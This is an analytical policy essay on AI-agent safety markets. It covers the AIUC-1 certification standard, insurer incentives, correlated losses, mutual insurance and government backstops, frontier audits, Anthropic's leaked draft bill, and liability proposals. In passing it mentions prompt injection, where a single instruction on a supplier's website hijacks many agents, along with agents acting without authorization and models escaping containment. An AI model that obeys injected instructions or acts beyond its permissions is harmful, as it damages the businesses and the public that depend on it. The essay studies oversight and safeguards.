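Cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach, and estimates of the share it covers of all cyber losses in the economy range from 1% to 10%. So insurers have had less at stake in cybersecurity than the size of the problem suggests.

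Insurers have made some progress. They now largely agree on some minimum controls, including multi-factor authentication, and they use automated scans to check customers more often. But they learned what to demand by paying claims, and learning that way would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC's answer for agents is a standard called AIUC-1, which it launched in 2025 and updates every quarter. The company's July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, comes with the full list of requirements and controls (AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). There are 51 active requirements, in six domains:

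| Domain | Active requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
| Security | 10 | Stop agents from taking unauthorized actions |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful or out-of-scope output |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Log what the system does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent catastrophic misuse |

Some requirements are optional, and the details depend on what the agent can do. Certification works like this:

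1. The company chooses which agent to certify and hires an auditor that AIUC has accredited.
2. The auditor collects evidence and assesses the controls.
3. AIUC tests the agent itself.
4. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate, which the company renews every year.
5. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

The security company Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the number of attack scenarios at more than 5,000. The testing improves on a SOC 2 report.

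ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get certified, according to *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) by Aguardic, which sells software for meeting the requirements. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author has joined the consortium behind the standard, names Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among its members. Their membership shows large companies are interested, but it doesn't mean their agents are certified.

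The ordinary requirements may be the most useful for preventing a catastrophe. Requirement D003 restricts an agent to approved tools, checks what it tries to do with them, and caps its transactions. D004 has outside experts test those restrictions at least every three months. An insurer wants these requirements because they stop bad refunds and misdirected payments, but such limits also have high spillover.

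Even this standard has gaps. It divides controls into those a company should adopt and those it may adopt. Having a person approve sensitive actions is optional, so a company could certify a finance agent that makes large payments without anybody's approval. Keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected is also optional, as is having a way to pause or stop the system. The company does need a plan for security breaches, and the standard suggests that the plan include a way to freeze the system.

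### What counts as evidence on catastrophic misuse

The two requirements in the society domain deal directly with catastrophes. F001 covers cyberattacks, and F002 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are mandatory, according to Aguardic and Resilient Cyber.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, warns that documents alone can satisfy controls in the safety and society domains. The standard's text confirms this for society, where both requirements, F001 and F002, are to "implement or document guardrails". The only item a company should provide is the model developer's results from testing for the dangerous capability, along with the developer's mitigations. Detecting and blocking malicious requests (F001) and monitoring for signs of weapons development (F002) are optional.

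A company that builds an agent on a leading model could therefore meet F002 by filing a document that the model's developer has already published. Aguardic calls collecting these documents "manual but straightforward". F002 sets no minimum result for the model's tests. An auditor might object to alarming results, but the wording doesn't require an objection.

The warning is only partly right for the safety domain. A company can meet some of the domain's requirements with documents alone, such as defining categories of risk. But three requirements call for outside experts to test for harmful or out-of-scope outputs at least every quarter, and a document from the developer wouldn't satisfy those.

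It makes sense to rely on developers for F001 and F002, because they are better placed to run these tests and making 1,000 deployers try would waste a lot of money. But then the certificate adds hardly any new information about catastrophic misuse. A bank that sees it learns that a supplier has filed, and perhaps read, the developer's account of its own model.

### One company that tests, certifies and insures

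AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies that were paid by the companies they rated, and cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. The vendor also chooses its auditor, which brings back the problem of certified companies paying the people who assess them.

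AIUC's founders reply that the insurance has the opposite effect, because the company would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This argument is good, though limited. A certifier that pays claims has more reason to be strict than one that only collects fees, and it will also learn more from failures.

How well this works depends on the contracts, though. If a company buys only the certificate, its agent's failure embarrasses AIUC but costs it no money. The share of each claim that AIUC pays also matters. Many specialists in new kinds of insurance write policies on behalf of larger insurers, which bear most of the loss. If AIUC bore a tenth of the loss in the earlier example, passing the weak customer would cost it $20,000 a year, which is no more than the lenient certifier earned in fees. AIUC could strengthen its case a lot by publishing how much of each claim it pays, how many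 agents fail its tests, and how often certified agents lead to claims.

Separating the roles would still leave every certified agent facing the same set of tests. If those tests miss a weakness, thousands of companies could have it and all feel safe. AIUC similarly warns in its own filing that relying on a few assurance providers or methods could create "correlated false confidence", and that certificates should never replace the judgment of companies and their supervisors.

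### Where the insurer's interest stops

Neither AIUC nor any other insurer has much financial reason to make F002 stricter. If an insurer sold the hypothetical company a policy with a $20 million limit, it would pay at most that much for the company's $1 trillion catastrophe, even if the policy covered it.

| Who | Most they can lose | Value of halving the chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
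| Insurer with a $20 million limit | $20 million | $100 a year |
| Insurer with a $50 million limit | $50 million | $250 a year |
| The company | $2 billion | $10,000 a year |
| Society | $1 trillion | $5 million a year |

The insurer has even less reason than the company to prevent the catastrophe. But halving the chance of the ordinary incident saves the insurer $200,000 a year, so it will inspect for that risk.

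Insurers can therefore support the optimistic argument only where there is overlap, meaning that the same safeguards prevent both ordinary claims and disasters. For example, if the limits on an agent's credentials that prevent bad payments also prevent blackouts, an insurer that checks them carefully protects everybody. But insurers aren't useful checkers for dangers that have no ordinary version leading to claims, such as an agent helping someone develop a pathogen.

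Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle with deliberate misuse of AI, as they have with cyberattacks, and say that insurance can't replace law enforcement.

### Policies that never mention AI

Many insurers don't yet check agents at all, because they cover them by accident. A general liability or cyber policy that never mentions AI may still cover losses an agent causes, which insurers call silent coverage. An insurer that hasn't asked about a customer's agents can't charge more for the dangerous ones. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026. That can only be a rough estimate, since they also quote a complaint that insurers have no data on their exposure.

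Insurers may also be too relaxed. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap is large.

Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced language in January 2026 that lets insurers remove generative AI from general liability cover. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. By July, state regulators had approved over 80% of such exclusion forms.

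An exclusion makes a company try harder to prevent its agent's mistakes, because the company has to pay for them itself. But it removes the insurer's reason to check the agent, and if the company goes bankrupt, its victims may get very little.

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, either as an addition to a cyber policy or as a separate policy. The separate policies cover problems such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright violations, with limits of up to $50 million. That would pay for an ordinary incident, but only 0.1% of the $50 billion blackout. Trout and colleagues describe the products as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. They believe limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and policy wording. AIUC needs the same cooperation to grow.

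These policies could still create useful demand for trust tools. If a policy excludes failures of the underlying model, someone has to work out whether a false payment came from the model or from the way the company set up its agent. That may be impossible without detailed logs, so the insurer has a direct reason to require good audit tools and to check that they work before it has to argue about a claim.

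### When every customer claims at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. In the earlier example, 1,000 companies each had a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, an insurer that covers them all needs $20 million to pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. If they all lose money at once because they share a faulty gateway, the insurer needs $1 billion, even though claims average $10 million a year in both cases.

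If keeping that much money available costs the insurer 5% a year, each company's premium has to be about $11,000 in the first case and $60,000 in the second. A company that switched to a different gateway could save $49,000. The market for trust tools gave the companies no reason to avoid the popular gateway, but insurance could give them one here.

AI agents could produce correlated losses in many ways. Trout and colleagues say that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. (Elsewhere they give this figure as a share of the market for paid business access to models, which would exclude companies running free models on their own computers.) Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents need. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. A single court ruling could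 also make thousands of deployers liable for something that used to cost them nothing.

Most companies that build agents can switch to another developer's model if one fails, and developers usually fix known flaws quickly. None of these correlated failures has yet caused a major loss. But switching helps only if someone notices the failure, and a model that makes bad decisions undetected may do a lot of damage before then.

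Insurers mostly deal with correlated losses by excluding them or keeping limits low. Trout and colleagues recommend this too, at least for failures at the major developers, until insurers understand the risk better. This is a sensible way to stay solvent, but an insurer that has excluded the shared failure no longer needs the $1 billion, so it has no reason to offer the $49,000 discount.

There is also a limit to what all private insurers could pay together. Trout and colleagues think the industry could survive a catastrophe that cost it up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They expect limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones, such as a pandemic started with the help of AI. They conclude that governments would have to provide most of the money for anything on that scale. Some of them work for companies that would like to sell more insurance,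 so I find this admission more convincing than their forecasts for 2030.

### A mutual for AI developers

One proposal for the uninsurable part is a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The largest AI developers would insure each other against catastrophes and set safety rules for themselves.

The model comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and collects incident reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, supports it by giving discounts to operators that do well. Serious incidents then fell sharply, but government regulators also became stricter after the accident, so the mutual deserves only part of the credit.

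Nuclear insurers judged the risk of a serious incident well, even with few accidents to learn from. They estimated it at about 1 in 400 per year of reactor operation, which a later study found was roughly right. The estimate in a government report at the time was 1 in 20,000. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that nobody can price rare disasters. But the insurers needed inspectors with engineering skills and access to the plants, and the plants didn't change much from year to year.

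If five developers formed a mutual insurer that split all losses equally, and one of them caused $10 billion of damage, each would pay $2 billion. The other four would have good reason to inspect the fifth. But the careless member would pay $2 billion instead of $10 billion, so it would have less incentive to prevent damage. The mutual would do more good than harm only if its inspectors were strict and it charged risky members more.

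Strict inspection may be harder for AI than it was for nuclear reactors. Most American reactor operators were regulated utilities with their own territories, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers are direct rivals, and the most important things to inspect are their unreleased models. But they too fear that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, a fear that helped bring the reactor operators together.

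### Government backstops

A mutual of a few companies would still run out of money in a large enough catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, handles this by splitting the cost into three layers. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, reactor operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

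If AI had the same arrangement, the two private layers would pay 27% of the $50 billion blackout, compared with 4% from a company worth $2 billion that caused it. That would give insurers and developers a substantial reason to prevent it. But they would pay only 1.35% of the $1 trillion catastrophe, so halving its chance would be worth $67,500 a year to them and $5 million a year to society. Such a backstop ensures that victims are paid, but it leaves most of the incentive problem in place for the worst disasters. Fixing that would require much larger private layers, which the leading AI developers might be able to afford.

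Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds, earning interest in normal years and losing their money if a specified disaster happens. The bond's price would also reflect how likely investors think the disaster is. But developers know far more about their models than investors do, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

None of this works for human extinction caused by AI, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. Trout and colleagues suggest covering smaller disasters with similar causes, since preventing those might also reduce the risk of extinction. This relies on the overlap premise again and has the same weakness. A mutual would learn from accidents its members survived, and an accident that caused extinction might not resemble those.

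There is a case for agreeing on a backstop before anything goes wrong. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, insurers quickly excluded terrorism. Airlines and builders couldn't get the cover their contracts required, so planes and construction projects stopped until governments stepped in. The US government then promised to share future losses, and insurers returned. But there is evidence that this promise, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy, made the people it protected less careful.

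A government that agrees to the backstop in advance could charge developers for it, or make it conditional on security measures and disclosure. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of what models can do.

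## Rules that would change what the market supplies

Companies spend heavily on cybersecurity, but rules created much of that demand. Every American state requires companies that lose customers' data to notify those customers, and shops that accept cards have to meet the card industry's security standard. So cybersecurity doesn't show what a market supplies without pressure from governments or powerful business partners, but its record of how well some rules work can help in judging the rules proposed for AI.

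### Laws that make companies admit breaches

California passed the first American breach-notification law, and by the end of 2009, 45 states had one. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They measured how complaints changed in each state after its law took effect, compared with states that had no law at the time, and allowed for differences in income, unemployment and other fraud. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

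Identity theft cost American companies and consumers about $56 billion in 2005, and breaches caused up to 35% of the cases with a known origin. If breaches caused the same share of the losses, a 6.1% reduction would save about $1.2 billion a year. But Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an early version of the study found a reduction of only 2%, and a later draft found 5.7%. The estimate would also be unreliable if states passed laws because identity theft was rising, though Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more of it didn't act sooner.

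These laws could work in two ways. Customers who hear about a breach can cancel their cards, and companies may improve their security for fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for that loss at the retailer Home Depot, where thieves took 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a competing Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, since angry customers can only leave if they have somewhere else to go. They found no drop in sales. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 10%, but the figures for store visits make a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. (The method would miss customers who left both groups of stores equally.)

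Disclosure rules may do more when they require notice to a regulator. A study by legal scholar Aniket Kesari, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, found that basic data breach disclosure rules had small effects, while a duty to notify state regulators reduced identity theft reports by about 10%. Laws that also covered low-risk breaches increased these reports by about 4%.

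Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, much as the US securities regulator does for cyberattacks. They also suggest a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled on NASA's system for reporting aviation problems. Such reporting would mainly make the premise that buyers can see a tool's quality more realistic. A database covering 1,000 companies like the hypothetical one would collect about 20 ordinary incidents a year, and if the reports named the tools involved, buyers could learn which ones fail.

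Disclosure can't reveal dangers that have never caused an incident, or incidents that a company doesn't notice. Some critics of breach notification laws worried that people would stop reading the notices. Others thought the laws were unnecessary because companies already bore about 90% of the cost of identity theft. The second objection is partly valid for misdirected payments, but not for a catastrophe in which outsiders suffer almost all the harm.

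### The card industry's private rules

Visa published the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, usually called PCI, in 2004. The card networks now run it through a joint council. A shop must show its bank that it complies or risk losing the account it uses to accept cards. Most online shops do this by filling in a questionnaire and passing a quarterly remote scan, while the largest also need an on-site audit.

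The networks therefore created customers for scanning companies, but many of the scans were poor. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a fake online shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off, then hired six scanning services costing $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. They also checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them.

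Even companies that pass may not stay secure. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that full compliance fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019. The 2019 figure comes from 334 assessments in 60 countries, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* found that fewer than half of organizations had a program that reliably kept their controls working, and that many took a "fire and forget" approach. Verizon helps companies with compliance, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they need help.

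PCI may still have helped, since nobody knows how insecure the shops would have been without it. But its record shows that a rule can create demand for checks without making them better. A shop that only wants to keep its bank account has little reason to buy a better scan. The standard also reflects the interests of the companies that wrote it. Card networks and banks lose money to card fraud, so they protect card numbers. A similar private rule for agents would probably cover misdirected payments well but leave out risks involving pathogens.

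### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a way to combine compulsory demand with better checks. A government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private companies apply for licenses to regulate, and must show that their methods achieve those results. Every bank, carmaker or social media company the rule covers must hire one of these private regulators, but may choose which. The government audits the regulators and can withdraw their licenses.

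Suppose a government wanted finance agents to send fewer than one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. One private regulator might inspect each bank's permissions, while another might build software that automatically samples the bank's transactions. They would compete to meet the target at low cost, and could start before legislators understood prompt injection. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce inspection tools that governments are unlikely to build themselves. They want elected governments, not industry committees, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

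The proposal would make the demand premise hold by making the purchase compulsory. It could also make checkers more honest, because a lenient one could lose a valuable license. The lenient certifier in the earlier example, whose business was worth $30 million, would become strict if its yearly chance of exposure rose above 3.3%. If a scarce license made the business worth $200 million, that threshold would fall to 0.5%. But scarce licenses also reduce competition and raise prices.

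Catastrophes are much harder to fit into the model. A government can count misdirected payments but not disasters that have never happened, so it would have to judge private regulators by their tests. It would then need people who could tell a good dangerous-capability evaluation from a bad one, and the shortage of such people was one reason for hiring private regulators. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances.

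### Verification organizations and frontier audits

Hadfield and Clark would use compulsion, but California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, offered developers a reward. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would approve private organizations to certify AI systems, and a developer with a certificate would have a defense if sued for injury or property damage.

That would create strong demand for certificates. Suppose legal liability makes up half of the $400,000 a year that the hypothetical company expects to lose from ordinary incidents. A certificate that protected it completely from liability would be worth up to $220,000 a year, including $20,000 for the catastrophe. But the certificate would be worth just as much if the test were easy, so the company would look for the easiest test the state accepted. Injured people would also find it harder to recover their losses. Letting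 victims rebut the defense in court would reduce both problems, but it would also make the certificate less valuable.

The bill did not pass in 2025, and more recent bills rely on compulsion:

- Illinois: the legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, its main distinguishing feature is a requirement for independent audits.
- Massachusetts: a proposal in the state senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big technology companies over it.
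- Congress: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require licensed evaluators to assess frontier developers. Congress has not passed it.

The federal bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, which divides people who otherwise like it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override too much state law. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition to that draft among industry, civil society and labor groups.

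AVERI, a research institute that promotes the auditing of AI developers, published a more detailed plan for the audits in January 2026. Auditors would have secure access to a developer's unpublished information. They would check whether the developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet outside standards. The lowest of the plan's four levels of assurance resembles the best reviews that developers allow today, which are short and give limited access. The highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

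Auditing is the most direct attempt to make the honest-checkers premise hold for frontier developers. An audit could also cover models that a company uses only internally, which no product for deployers can do. But unless a law requires the audits, developers can refuse them, and they have good commercial reasons to protect their secrets. The highest level of audit also needs methods that nobody has developed yet.

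### The draft bill from Anthropic

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require independent evaluators to assess frontier developers regularly. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

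The draft bill would create a market for evaluators with hardly any rules about quality, so it is a good test case for whether competition would make them strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim also quotes Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

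Evidence from other markets supports Bullock. The rule on payment would prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. But an evaluator that charges $2 million a year could still lose next year's fee by being strict. Drivers in New York pay for an emissions test whether or not the car passes, but garages that failed more cars were more likely to lose customers.

Some pressures would work against lax evaluation. Only about five developers would be hiring evaluators, and journalists, investors and rival companies would watch whom they chose. A developer that wanted the public to trust its models might choose the strictest evaluator it could find. An evaluator that hid an imminent risk would also break the law. But these pressures are weakest for a developer with something to hide, and an evaluator that didn't look hard enough to find a risk would have nothing to report.

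Competition under this draft would therefore probably lead to lenient evaluations. Licensing evaluators might not make them much stricter by itself. New York licenses its garages, and the card industry's council approves scanning companies. A license helps mainly if someone repeats part of the evaluator's work and withdraws the license when the results don't match. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund would also help, as it did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

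The draft would also make it hard to act on a bad report. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluator. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm of not blocking it. Hashim thinks the draft does improve on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on developers' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

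Anthropic initially defended the draft. Its spokesperson said that it reflected a framework the company had advocated since June and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a longer reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes it at length:

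- The draft put some of the company's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out others.
- Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws, partly to make clear that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.
- The power to block a model needs protection against abuse, but the bar should not be so high that the government can never use it.
- The thresholds came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.

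Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model before arguing about it in court, especially since the government's only source of information from inside the company may be an evaluator the developer chose.

Anthropic's own people have argued for more than the draft contained. Jack Clark, a cofounder, coauthored the proposal for licensed private regulators. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for tests by government agencies or by private organizations they license. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task.

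The company's worry about abuse deserves some weight. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. An agency that can withdraw an evaluator's license could use that power to punish a developer it dislikes. But that risk is a reason to let evaluators and developers appeal, not to leave the quality of evaluations to the market.

### Punitive damages for harm nobody could pay for

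Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would strengthen demand through the courts. A company worth $2 billion cannot pay $1 trillion in damages, but a company that risks causing that much harm may first cause a smaller incident that it can pay for. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in these smaller cases to charge the company for the larger, uninsurable risk it took.

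If the catastrophe has a yearly chance p and would do harm L, and a smaller warning incident has a yearly chance q, the extra damages for each warning incident should be about

p × L / q

For the hypothetical company, p × L is $10 million a year. If its agent has a 1% chance each year of switching off a substation without permission, damages of $1 billion per incident would make the company's expected payment $10 million a year too. A safeguard that halved both p and that 1% chance would be worth about $5 million a year to the company, the same as its value to society.

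The proposal depends on warning incidents being fairly common. If the chance of one were only 1 in 1,000, the damages would have to be $10 billion, and the company would go bankrupt after paying a fifth of that. With these figures, the proposal works in full only if the company can expect a warning incident at least once every 200 years. It would not cover a danger that gives no warning before the catastrophe.

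Courts would also have to estimate p. The nuclear insurers' estimate of the risk of a serious incident was 50 times the government report's, and a court that relied on the wrong one would get the damages wrong by the same factor. Developers could reasonably object to paying $1 billion based on such an uncertain estimate.

American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the substation incident did $20 million of damage, an extra $1 billion in punitive damages would be 50 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes also considered the harm that could have happened, which might help justify such an award, but it could still be struck down.

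### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require companies to insure against the harm their agents might do, as most American states require of drivers. Weil would combine this with punitive damages so that victims get paid. This would partly fix the problem with the demand premise by putting more money at stake, and would give insurers a reason to check their customers.

How much mandatory insurance helps depends on the amount of cover. If the hypothetical company had to carry $10 billion of insurance, halving the chance of the catastrophe would save its insurer $50,000 a year on average. With the company's own saving of $10,000, the total would be $60,000, six times as much as before but still far below the $5 million that society would gain. Insurers don't sell $10 billion policies for AI. The largest separate policies cover about $50 million, which the company could pay without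 insurance.

A requirement of that size would do more to limit the risk from small companies. A startup with $1 million in assets would have 50 times as much at stake if it had to carry $50 million of cover, and its insurer might refuse to let it run a dangerous agent. Small companies would therefore have the strongest reason to object, especially if the premium depended on their size rather than their safeguards. If insurers sold every customer the same policy, those customers would have less reason to be careful about ordinary losses.

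### Government purchasing

Governments buy a lot of software and can set conditions on those purchases without regulating anybody else. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments write effective private standards into their purchasing requirements. For example, a government could refuse to buy agents from developers that won't accept a frontier audit.

Having the government pay for safety improvements through its contracts is one of the few proposals that could strengthen overlap. In the earlier comparison of two tools, a vendor that raised a tool's reduction in catastrophic risk from 1% to 30% could charge an ordinary customer only $5,800 a year more. If the improvement cost $3 million to develop, the vendor would need more than 500 customers to recover that in a year. If a government contract paid for the improvement, the vendor would not have to recover the cost from customers and could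 include the improvement in the version it sells to everybody.

Purchasing rules are also quick to change, but they reach only companies that want government customers. Without independent advice on which tools reduce catastrophic risk, officials would choose the product with the best paperwork. An agency that urgently wanted the most capable model might ask for an exemption, and many exemptions might make a strict purchasing policy ineffective.

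### Infrastructure that no single company would build

Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* uses the term "agent infrastructure" for the systems that let agents identify themselves, receive limited permissions and deal with one another. Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thinks private companies will build most of it. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers have good reason to offer spending limits, undo functions and previews of an agent's next actions. Websites will also want to distinguish useful agents from spammers.

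Chan expects weaker incentives where the danger comes from many companies' agents at once. If several businesses use the same agent to manage their stock, an attacker could hijack all of them with one instruction on a supplier's website. Two kinds of shared infrastructure could help:

- Joint monitoring would combine anonymous data from many companies to find early signs of a large failure. It could notice a poisoned invoice that 300 companies had each seen only once.
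- Circuit breakers would temporarily restrict agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast.

A government could create the missing demand for tools that address shared dangers by paying for them itself. Public funding would not help much with a danger inside one developer.

Chan nevertheless recommends that governments do little for now beyond letting agents verify official IDs, monitoring how well private infrastructure works, and intervening if evidence of failure appears. Governments may lack the technical skill to build good systems, companies may lobby to weaken them, and users may fear surveillance. These are good reasons to let banks and cloud companies build the everyday systems.

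Waiting for the market to fail is riskier for the emergency systems, because the evidence of failure may be a disaster. Chan notes that US regulators standardized circuit breakers only after the 1987 stock market crash, and that the council that watches for threats to the whole financial system was set up after the 2008 crisis. A government could design and test a circuit breaker for agents in power grids before a disaster, at modest cost, even if it left everything else to the market.

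### How rules can make things worse

All these proposals assume that somebody can write a sensible rule, keep it current and resist pressure from the companies it covers. This can be slow even without a legislature. The PCI council published version 4.0 of its standard in March 2022, and the last of the new requirements took effect in March 2025. If the length of task an agent can complete doubled every four months, the rate mentioned earlier, it would grow about 500-fold in those three years. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, but companies then have to keep adjusting.

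Companies that dominate a market may also shape its rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. That could mean legislators preferred tested ideas, or that they let the industry decide. In either case, a rule that copies current practice adds little safety. It may still burden a new competitor with fewer lawyers, though revenue thresholds like California's protect small developers. Licensed evaluators would also have reasons to lobby for frequent audits and few new licenses.

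Compliance can also take money from protection that works. Suppose a security officer has $500,000 a year, and a new rule requires documentation that costs $200,000. If the budget stays the same, the officer may have to cancel the gateway that stops the finance agent from reaching the payroll database. The company would then be less safe, even though it complied with the new rule. This doesn't happen if the company raises the budget, and a rule that required the gateway would direct money toward protection.

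Finally, a rule can preserve the tools that existed when it was written. A law that required prompt-injection filters would guarantee sales for a product that at least one analyst expects larger platforms to absorb. If the law also named BIPIA as the official test, it would favor detectors like PIGuard, which did well on that benchmark but badly on AgentDojo. A rule that no agent may switch off more than one substation without a person's approval would stay useful longer, because it leaves the choice of tools open and an inspector can test compliance directly.

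These objections are strongest against detailed rules for deployers' tools, because ordinary losses already give companies some reason to choose well. They are weaker against rules for frontier evaluations and shared emergency systems, because there is no adequate private alternative for those rules to crowd out.

### The proposals against the four premises

In the table, "yes" means a proposal would largely repair the premise within its scope, and "partly" means it would help under favorable conditions. The ratings assume competent enforcement.

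| Proposal | Demand | Overlap | Visible quality | Honest checkers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident disclosure | Partly | No | Partly | No | Dangers with no earlier incidents |
| Licensed private regulators | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Results that nobody can measure |
| Voluntary certificates with a legal defense | Partly | No | No | Partly | Demand for the easiest test |
| Frontier audits, if voluntary | No | No | Partly | Yes | Developers that refuse |
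| Anthropic's draft bill | Partly | No | No | No | Evaluators that compete on leniency |
| Punitive damages | Partly | No | No | No | Catastrophes without warning incidents |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly | No | No | Partly | Harm above the policy limit |
| Government purchasing | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Companies with no government customers |
| Public monitoring and circuit breakers | Yes, for shared dangers | No | Partly | No | Dangers inside one developer |
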